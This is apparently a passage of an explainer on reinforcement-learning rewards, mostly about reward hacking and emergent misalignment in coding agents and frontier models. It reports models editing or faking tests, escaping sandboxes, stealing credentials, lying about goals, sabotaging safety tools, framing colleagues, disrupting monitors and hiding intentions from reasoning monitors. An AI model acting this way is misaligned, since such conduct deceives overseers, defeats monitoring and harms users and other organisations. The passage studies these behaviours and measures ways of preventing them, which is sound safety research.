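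Using laboratory tests as the reward would be expensive. Even with just one question per step, a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 10,400 steps and 16 answers to each question, would need more than 166,000 tests. Many would also be uninformative. If each design had a 10% chance of binding, all the designs in a group of eight would fail about 43% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Measuring how strongly each protein binds would distinguish between the failures, as long as the differences were larger than the measurement error.

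A designer could replace most of the tests with a model that predicts binding, but training would then favor proteins that the model wrongly predicts will bind. Even real binding is a proxy if the goal is a medicine. A protein that sticks to almost everything would pass a test against only the intended target but would make a bad drug.

### Forecasts that time will grade

A forecaster can't check an answer when giving it, but eventually the event happens or it doesn't. The designer then needs a *scoring rule*, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A common one is the Brier score,

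(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The square is there to make honesty the best policy. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. If the designer used the distance between p and o without squaring it, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and training would teach the model to forecast 0% or 100%.

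A single outcome, however, is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and one model forecasts 70% while another forecasts 90%. The overconfident model gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over many such questions, the model that forecasts 70% has an average score of 0.21, against 0.25 for the overconfident one (lower is better). It takes about 80 independent questions before this gap is twice as large as its typical random error.

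Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). It learned from about 110,000 questions whose answers were already known, most of them generated automatically. When the researchers combined seven forecasts for each test question, the Brier score was about 0.19, matching OpenAI's o1, a much stronger general model. The trained model was also better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

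Turtel and colleagues had to change the group update for this task. If all eight forecasts for a question lie between 60% and 62% and the event happens, the rewards are almost equal. Dividing by their standard deviation still gives the highest forecast a large advantage, much as if the forecasts had ranged from 10% to 90%, so they removed this division from their version of the method.

Using past questions avoids waiting years for a reward, but the answers have already been published. A model may have read about an event during its earlier training, or a news search may return an article written afterward. The question can also reveal the answer if its writer took it from a report of what happened. A model that finds the answer can say 99% and get a near-perfect score of 0.0001, which a forecaster without the answer could not reliably match. Training would then reward looking up or recalling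 answers, which is useless for predicting events that haven't happened yet.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated questions from daily news and used a fixed archive of articles to keep later information out. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. The safest test is still a question that nobody can answer yet, but it requires waiting for the outcome.

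### The "Era of Experience" debate

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI in general to learn from rewards like these. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that most language models learn from "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

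In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of an AI system's actions in the world. People can still supply these rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tastes. An expert who judges the recipe only by reading it does not supply a grounded reward, because the judgment comes before any result. The other signals they list include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit and likes.

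No single signal fits every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines signals according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would adjust over time based on how satisfied the user is. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarizes their case that this could be safe. Agents could learn to recognize unintended consequences, and slow real-world processes such as medical studies would limit the pace of change.

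AlphaEvolve supports the claim about human limits. Nobody had to recognize a promising way to multiply matrices, because the evaluator could count the multiplications. But a reward grounded in measurement can still be the wrong one, as it was for Sakana's system, whose scores came from programs that ran on real chips. Yang and colleagues also note that rewards from an environment may still depend on rules and references that people made.

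User feedback would correct only the problems that users notice. Programmers caught Sakana's error quickly because anyone with the right chip could run the kernels. The harm from bad health advice might take decades to appear, and a user could be satisfied the whole time. Carbon dioxide levels have a different problem as a reward. So many other things affect them that one agent's contribution would be almost impossible to detect.

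Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Silver and Sutton leave open how to write a reward that makes a powerful agent safe. He expects agents trained on the rewards Silver and Sutton describe to treat people callously. His argument applies whether an agent explicitly thinks about its reward or has simply learned to behave callously.

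In the discussion under the post, Byrnes was fairly relaxed about lying and cheating by models from early 2025, and expected developers to train it away because they could detect it. The worry is about future systems that get nearly all their behavior from reinforcement learning. One commenter thought developers would patch every failure they tested for, and the patches would hold until a case came up that nobody had tested.

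Byrnes suggests studying the human drives behind kindness and friendship as a model for a better reward, but doesn't present this as a finished plan. When a commenter asked what would stop people with a drive to be admired from forming a group and endlessly admiring each other, Byrnes had no confident answer.

The cases so far support Byrnes on a narrower point, that a measurable reward can leave out something essential, but they don't test the prediction about callous agents. The CUDA Engineer produced code that people could inspect and discard, so developers had time to find the error and write a better test. They might not have that chance with an agent that could hide its mistakes or do irreversible damage.

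Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investors Huang and Lin describe a planned "superlearner" that would use no imitation or pre-training on human data. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver proposes placing agents in simulations but gives few details. The company had apparently published no research papers by early December 2026.

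This plan goes further than the evidence from mathematics and programming. AlphaProof first learned from human proofs, and AlphaEvolve depends on language models trained on human text. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but the rules of Go completely describe its world. A simulation of anything that is harder to describe completely would contain its builders' assumptions, and an agent could earn its reward by exploiting any that are wrong.

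## Programming rewarded by software tests

A program that a model writes in training can run on a real computer, so programming needs no simulated world. The designer still has to decide whether the program is correct, usually with software tests. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one.

Programmers write tests for their own use, so many training tasks already exist. Some are short puzzles, and others are bug reports from real projects, with tests that fail until someone fixes the bug. The policy writes or edits the code, a checker runs the tests, and the reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The designer needs to know how the fixed program should behave, but not how to fix it.

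### Passing tests without being correct

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and there are three tests:

| Year | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | No |
| 2024 | Yes |
| 2000 | Yes |

A model might write this function, which answers yes whenever the year is divisible by 4:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes all three tests, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The function is wrong about three years in every 400, so a hundred tests with random years would have only about a 53% chance of exposing the error. A test for 1900 would always catch it, but only someone who knows the rule about centuries would think to write that test. When a task is beyond the designers' own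 ability, they may not know which cases are tricky.

Another function could return yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year. It would also pass all three tests, but get 95 of the 97 leap years in a 400-year cycle wrong. Ten random tests would expose it about 93% of the time, and a proof of correctness in Lean would have to cover every year. The first function looks like an honest mistake and the second like cheating, but the checker gives both the same reward as a correct function.

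A coding agent is a model that can run commands and edit files. If it works on the same computer as the tests, it may also be able to pass by changing the tests or the program that scores them.

### What training on tests produced

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early case. During training on programming tasks, a reasoning model learned to make tests pass without doing the work. A weaker model detected far more of this behavior when it read the reasoning model's written reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

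METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw similar behavior in finished models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run.

METR suggests the model hacked more on RE-Bench than on HCAST because it could see the whole scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder. Part of the gap may also come from how METR looked for hacks. On RE-Bench, its staff read every run in the groups of tasks where they had found hacking among the high scores. On HCAST, they read only the runs that another model had flagged. When METR tried both ways of finding suspicious runs on an older model, each missed hacks that the other found, so the true rates may be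 higher.

The agent in CoastRunners had no concept of a race. By contrast, when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans fit the user's intentions, it answered no every time. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had hacked in a similar way.

METR's evaluations gave o3 no reward, so METR takes the model's hacking as evidence of what it had learned in training, where hacking probably did earn reward on similar tasks.

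### Tasks that only a hack can pass

Counting hacks is difficult when honest solutions can pass too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests to contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. It uses short problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and bugs in real projects from SWE-bench. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so a test might require 5 where the right answer is 4. The "conflicting" version also keeps the original test, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

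The agents could edit the tests but were instructed not to. They were also instructed to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

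These rates come from an artificial situation, and models would presumably hack less if they could succeed honestly. But a task that is too hard for a model creates the same situation in training. If the policy never solves the task, only hacks can earn a reward, and the group update then strongly favors a successful hack. Designers who want a system to surpass them need to train it on hard tasks, so they are likely to run into this problem.

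Agents also cheated more when Zhong and colleagues let them see which tests had failed and try again. The average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The average score on the original tasks rose too, from 80% to 83%, so a designer who removed the extra attempts would lose some honest solutions.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. In these tasks, a model has to hack, within set limits, to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking a rule in order to take a shortcut to the goal.

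All five models attempted this in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs each:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With this many runs, the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear trend with capability. It used another language model to look for cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some attempts. Asking the models was not a reliable check because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

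In one case, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published rates for how often agents running more recent models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

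GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The large differences are informative, but the small ones may not be. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%.

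AISI's rates and Gray Swan's can't be compared, because they measure different things:

| | AISI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a flag by hacking within set limits | Complete ordinary work |
| What counts | An attempt to use a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary |
| Rate | Share of 475 runs with an attempt | Share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios |

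A model in AISI's tasks is already looking for ways into computer systems, so it has many chances to enter one that is off limits. An agent tidying up storage has fewer such chances but can harm other users. Because the tasks differ, GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% on AISI's and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% on Gray Swan's don't show that OpenAI cut cheating by a factor of ten. A low rate could also mean either that a model has better aims or that it knows more about what the grader checks.

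Reward hacking rates also vary by benchmark. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 models from four developers on multi-step tool-use tasks.

Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may cheat more often when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

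According to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### Better tests and audited tasks

Hiding the tests is one way to stop an agent from exploiting them. When Zhong and colleagues did this on their impossible SWE-bench tasks, cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Part of the drop in cheating came from the setup, because an agent is unlikely to guess which wrong answer a hidden test requires. Hidden tests would stop a model from copying the expected answers for 2000 and 2024, but they would still reward the function that gets 1900 wrong unless one of them covered a year like 1900.

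Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided the loss in honest performance. It helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which still worked.

Extra tests can also help researchers find hacks after the fact, but perhaps only a little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect them: hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was very good at recognizing clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. A failed hidden test doesn't show whether the agent cheated or made an honest mistake. This matters less when the tests are used to set the reward, since a wrong program should get no reward in either case.

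Stricter tests made little difference to the small models in Zhang's experiment, but a more capable model or a longer run might expose gaps in the tests that those models missed.

Designers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past hacks of agent benchmarks and identified eight recurring kinds of flaw. They turned these into a checklist for benchmark designers and built an automated auditing tool called BenchJack. Training tasks could benefit from the same kind of audit, but a list based on past hacks may miss new ones.

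### Clearer instructions

Some hacking comes from unclear instructions. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess and the prompt described the task as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program available on the computer in all 20 attempts and did not disclose this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts are few, but the result suggests that a measured hacking rate can depend heavily on one phrase.

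Zhong and colleagues tested four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest told the model to pass all the tests without changing them, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

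Letting agents hand the problem to a person worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

METR had less success with o3 on a task to speed up a program. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. Perhaps METR's prompts worked less well because they only ruled out hacking, while the more successful prompts gave the model another acceptable way to finish.

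Instructions can also miss hacks nobody has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. To study this problem, researchers can compare prompts that describe the loophole with prompts that don't.

### Penalties for detected hacks

If a monitor can spot hacks, a designer can subtract reward for them. Suppose a passing program earns 1, a failing one earns 0, and a hack that the monitor catches earns −1. If a hack always passes the tests and the monitor catches it with probability d, its expected reward is

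(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and a detected hack earns −1. At a 65% detection rate, a hack has an expected reward of −0.30 and isn't worth trying. At 42%, its expected reward is 0.16, so training would favor hacking for a policy that can solve the task honestly only 5% of the time, since an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.05.

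Even a good monitor may become less effective during training. If it catches 90% of obvious hacks and 20% of subtle ones, training discourages the obvious ones and rewards the subtle ones. A bigger penalty could discourage both, but it would also do more harm whenever the monitor flagged legitimate work by mistake. METR's methods for finding hacks had very high false-positive rates, so people had to review the flagged runs.

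Baker and colleagues saw this problem when they added a penalty based on the model's written reasoning. Moderate training with the penalty produced a more capable and better-behaved model. With too much training, the model kept hacking but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. The penalty had turned the reasoning into a proxy for honest work, which the model could game just as it had gamed the tests used as a proxy for good work.

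METR recommends fixing the scoring function when a monitor finds a hack, instead of punishing the model. The hack then no longer raises the model's score, even in runs where the monitor would have missed it. This takes more work than a penalty, and somebody has to understand the hack well enough to fix the flaw.

Rejecting a hack may also not stop other agents from copying it if they can see it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a hack even when it was labeled as rejected.

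### Limiting how far the model changes

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to prevent reward hacking without detecting it or changing the reward. The method is based on the idea that a language model has a default persona, the assistant it acts as without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behavior in other contexts. The method, called persona-preserving regularization, trains the model under one prompt while penalizing changes in its behavior without that prompt.

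The penalty is proportional to the average of

log [ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ]

where x is a problem without the special prompt, y is an answer that the model now gives, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities of that answer under the current and original models. If an answer's probability rises from 20% to 40%, this term is about 0.7. If it rises from 0.01% to 50%, the term is about 8.5. The method therefore makes it expensive to adopt an answer that the original model would almost never have given, such as a newly discovered hack.

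Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a grader that had a known loophole. They compared their method with an ordinary penalty for moving away from the original model and with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt encourages the hack so that the model is less likely to carry it into other contexts. The first two columns of results are for a prompt that tells the model to act as a programmer:

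| Training | Accuracy | Hacking | Hacking when the prompt forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward alone | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Reward with ordinary penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| Reward with persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The model trained on the reward alone hacked about as often when its instructions forbade hacking as when they did not, so clearer instructions after training would not have fixed the problem. Persona-preserving regularization almost eliminated hacking and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The ordinary penalty also eliminated hacking but kept less of the gain. The evidence that it kept less is weaker, because the gap of 3.5 percentage points is about as large as the variation between training runs.

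The experiment used one small model and one loophole, and the model could already solve 38% of the problems. The penalty depends only on how unlikely an answer was before training. On a task that the model almost never solved, a correct answer would be as unlikely as a hack, so the penalty could discourage it too.

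## What models learn about the grader that rewards them

Persona-preserving regularization and inoculation prompting both aim to keep a hack learned on one kind of task from changing how a model behaves elsewhere. Such changes matter most to designers who can't check the model's work, because these designers rely on the model to behave well wherever their grader is weak. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model trained on hackable programming tasks also became deceptive and destructive in other settings. In July 2026 OpenAI and the AI safety company Apollo Research measured how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which is less visible than deception or destructiveness.

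### From cheating to sabotage

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, an Anthropic paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, is about *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), recounts an earlier case in which models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

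MacDiarmid and colleagues helped their model learn to hack by giving it descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests. In one version of the experiment, they trained it on invented documents containing these descriptions, and in another, they put the descriptions in its prompt. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) explain both versions and repeat them with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

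The model then trained by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, scores on all of Anthropic's misalignment tests rose sharply exactly when the model learned to hack.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes two of the changes. When someone asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then prepared a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* adds that the model framed colleagues and interfered with monitoring. In one test, a customer's request concealed an offer from a hacking group to free the model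 if it installed a backdoor. A grader that saw only the model's refusal would have counted it as good behavior, but the model refused only after deciding that the risk of getting caught was too high.

The effect is less regular in open models. Golechha and colleagues at AISI trained two sizes of the Olmo model on invented documents and then on hackable programming problems. In the monitor disruption test, the model can use blackmail to block a system that detects misalignment. In the framing test, the model works for a trading firm that will expand its AI trading if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model can invent a violation by a manager.

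| Olmo model | Disrupted the monitor | Framed a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, run 1 | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, run 2 | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| 32 billion parameters, run 1 | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

One test accounts for most of the average, and two runs of the same model can differ widely. The smaller model's increase is also hard to attribute to hacking, because a comparison model trained with the hacks blocked also became slightly more misaligned.

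Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests accepted only wrong answers, and the prompt described hacks, such as ending the program before any test had run. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

### Permission to cheat

Training on human feedback only partly repaired Anthropic's model. According to The Decoder, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks.

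Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model that hacking was allowed, worked better. The model still learned to hack, but it misbehaved far less in other ways. Prompts that strictly warned against hacking produced the most misalignment.

A hack earns the same reward whether the prompt forbids or allows hacking. Anthropic's theory is that permission changes what the model generalizes from the hack. If the prompt forbids hacking, the model disobeys every time it earns a reward by hacking, so training strengthens whatever leads it to disobey, which may include a general willingness to deceive. If the prompt allows hacking, the same action breaks no rule, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce disobedience.

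Anthropic uses the method in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks the company fails to detect. The method doesn't improve the model's work, because a model with permission to cheat still turns in programs that don't solve the problem.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models with permission to hack behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no benefit from giving permission.

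Standard tests may also miss misalignment that remains after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples of bad behavior with a permission prompt attached. The models then did well on standard tests, but behaved badly again when given prompts that resembled the permission prompt, even if those prompts had an innocent or opposite meaning. Mixing bad examples with good ones hid the problem in a similar way. After training on a mix that was 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 22.3% when it was also instructed to format its answer as Python code.

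These models learned from fixed examples, whereas Anthropic's model learned from rewards for its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on examples it had written itself, the hidden misalignment generally shrank but did not disappear.

A designer might want to give a model permission to reward hack in advance, to protect it during later training that someone else controls. Jose and Stastny tried this by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then described hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without training on the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment.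 The model's stated view of hacking was therefore a poor guide to how further training would affect it.

### Whether the setup caused the result

Anthropic's model had help discovering its hacks, which may matter because documents about reward hacking could teach a model to see it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 without telling them that any hacks existed.

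Both models learned to hack anyway. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment with prompts that condemned hacking in extreme terms. The models kept hacking but behaved no worse elsewhere, whereas warnings had made Anthropic's model behave worse.

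Yudelson and Ivanov don't know why their result differs. Both models can become misaligned, since training on insecure code made them so. One possibility is that their tasks called for many different hacks, so the models learned a set of tricks. A model that repeats one trick everywhere might instead come to treat cheating as part of its character. The training may also have been too weak. Documents can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny's Llama model became misaligned without them, although its prompt did describe the hacks.

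One commenter on the post knew of several earlier failed attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking, all unpublished. If there are many such failures, the published results make the effect look more reliable than it is.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, found a narrower kind of misalignment. Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

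But the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehavior that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of sabotaging research, which the 2025 model had done. The model's reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well on the task.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

A model is *reward-seeking* when it chooses its behavior based on what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a copy of the model saved partway through training. When a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

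Reward hacking and reward seeking can occur separately. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". This is hacking, but the model may do it out of habit, with no idea of a grader, as the boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon. A model that keeps a promise only because it thinks the grader is checking for honesty is seeking reward without hacking, and it does what its developers want for as long as it thinks so.

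In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that during part of o3's training, the model wrote more and more about how someone might grade or monitor its work, while successful hacking stayed very rare. The model showed no misalignment on two of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 paper.

Such a model might also pursue goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might aim for deployment, whatever its reward, and that this would pose different risks.

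### The grader gap

When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the task and one that pursues the grade behave alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a model may disbelieve it or recognize a test.

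Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes some programming style and adopts it, the model may have concluded that users like it too. The documents therefore set the grader against another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership. The researchers trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader wanted a behavior f and leadership wanted the opposite, and another copy to believe the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, so the model had no examples of the behavior to imitate. The measure is

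grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and leadership doesn't − rate of f when leadership wants f and the grader doesn't

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with leadership has a negative gap.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish a programming task. Here f is breaking the promise to complete the task. The researchers compared two checkpoints of o3:

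| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. Before it trained on any documents, it had already broken the promise about 87% of the time, so nearly all of the gap came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The model had probably been acting all along as if completion was what counted. In a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

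Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared these using log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, the gaps in the promise test are about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

Researchers trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, covering every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 programming tests, the model's preference for the grader's wishes over those of the other authorities grew during training. Its preferences among the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

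### Checking the measurement on known hackers

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap tracks a model's real aims by training three versions of GPT-OSS-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement identified the right authority for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader.

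They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to hack programming tests. GPT-OSS-120b's average grader gap on one style choice was 33 points before that training and 86 after it. Kimi K2.5's gap rose from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned less from the training. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so a habit of tampering with test files would not explain the larger gaps.

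Yudelson and Ivanov saw less of a general drive in their own versions of the same two models. In a maze task, a model could find the file that set its reward and exploit it, but it often didn't search thoroughly. The two results may be compatible, because following a preference that a model has already learned takes less initiative than finding a loophole.

### How far the o3 result goes

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the released model may seek reward less than they do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late checkpoint with the released o3. On the test with falsified reports, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. On an impossible programming task, however, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Where the reasoning mostly disappeared, the researchers can't yet tell whether the model's motives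 improved or the model just stopped writing them down.

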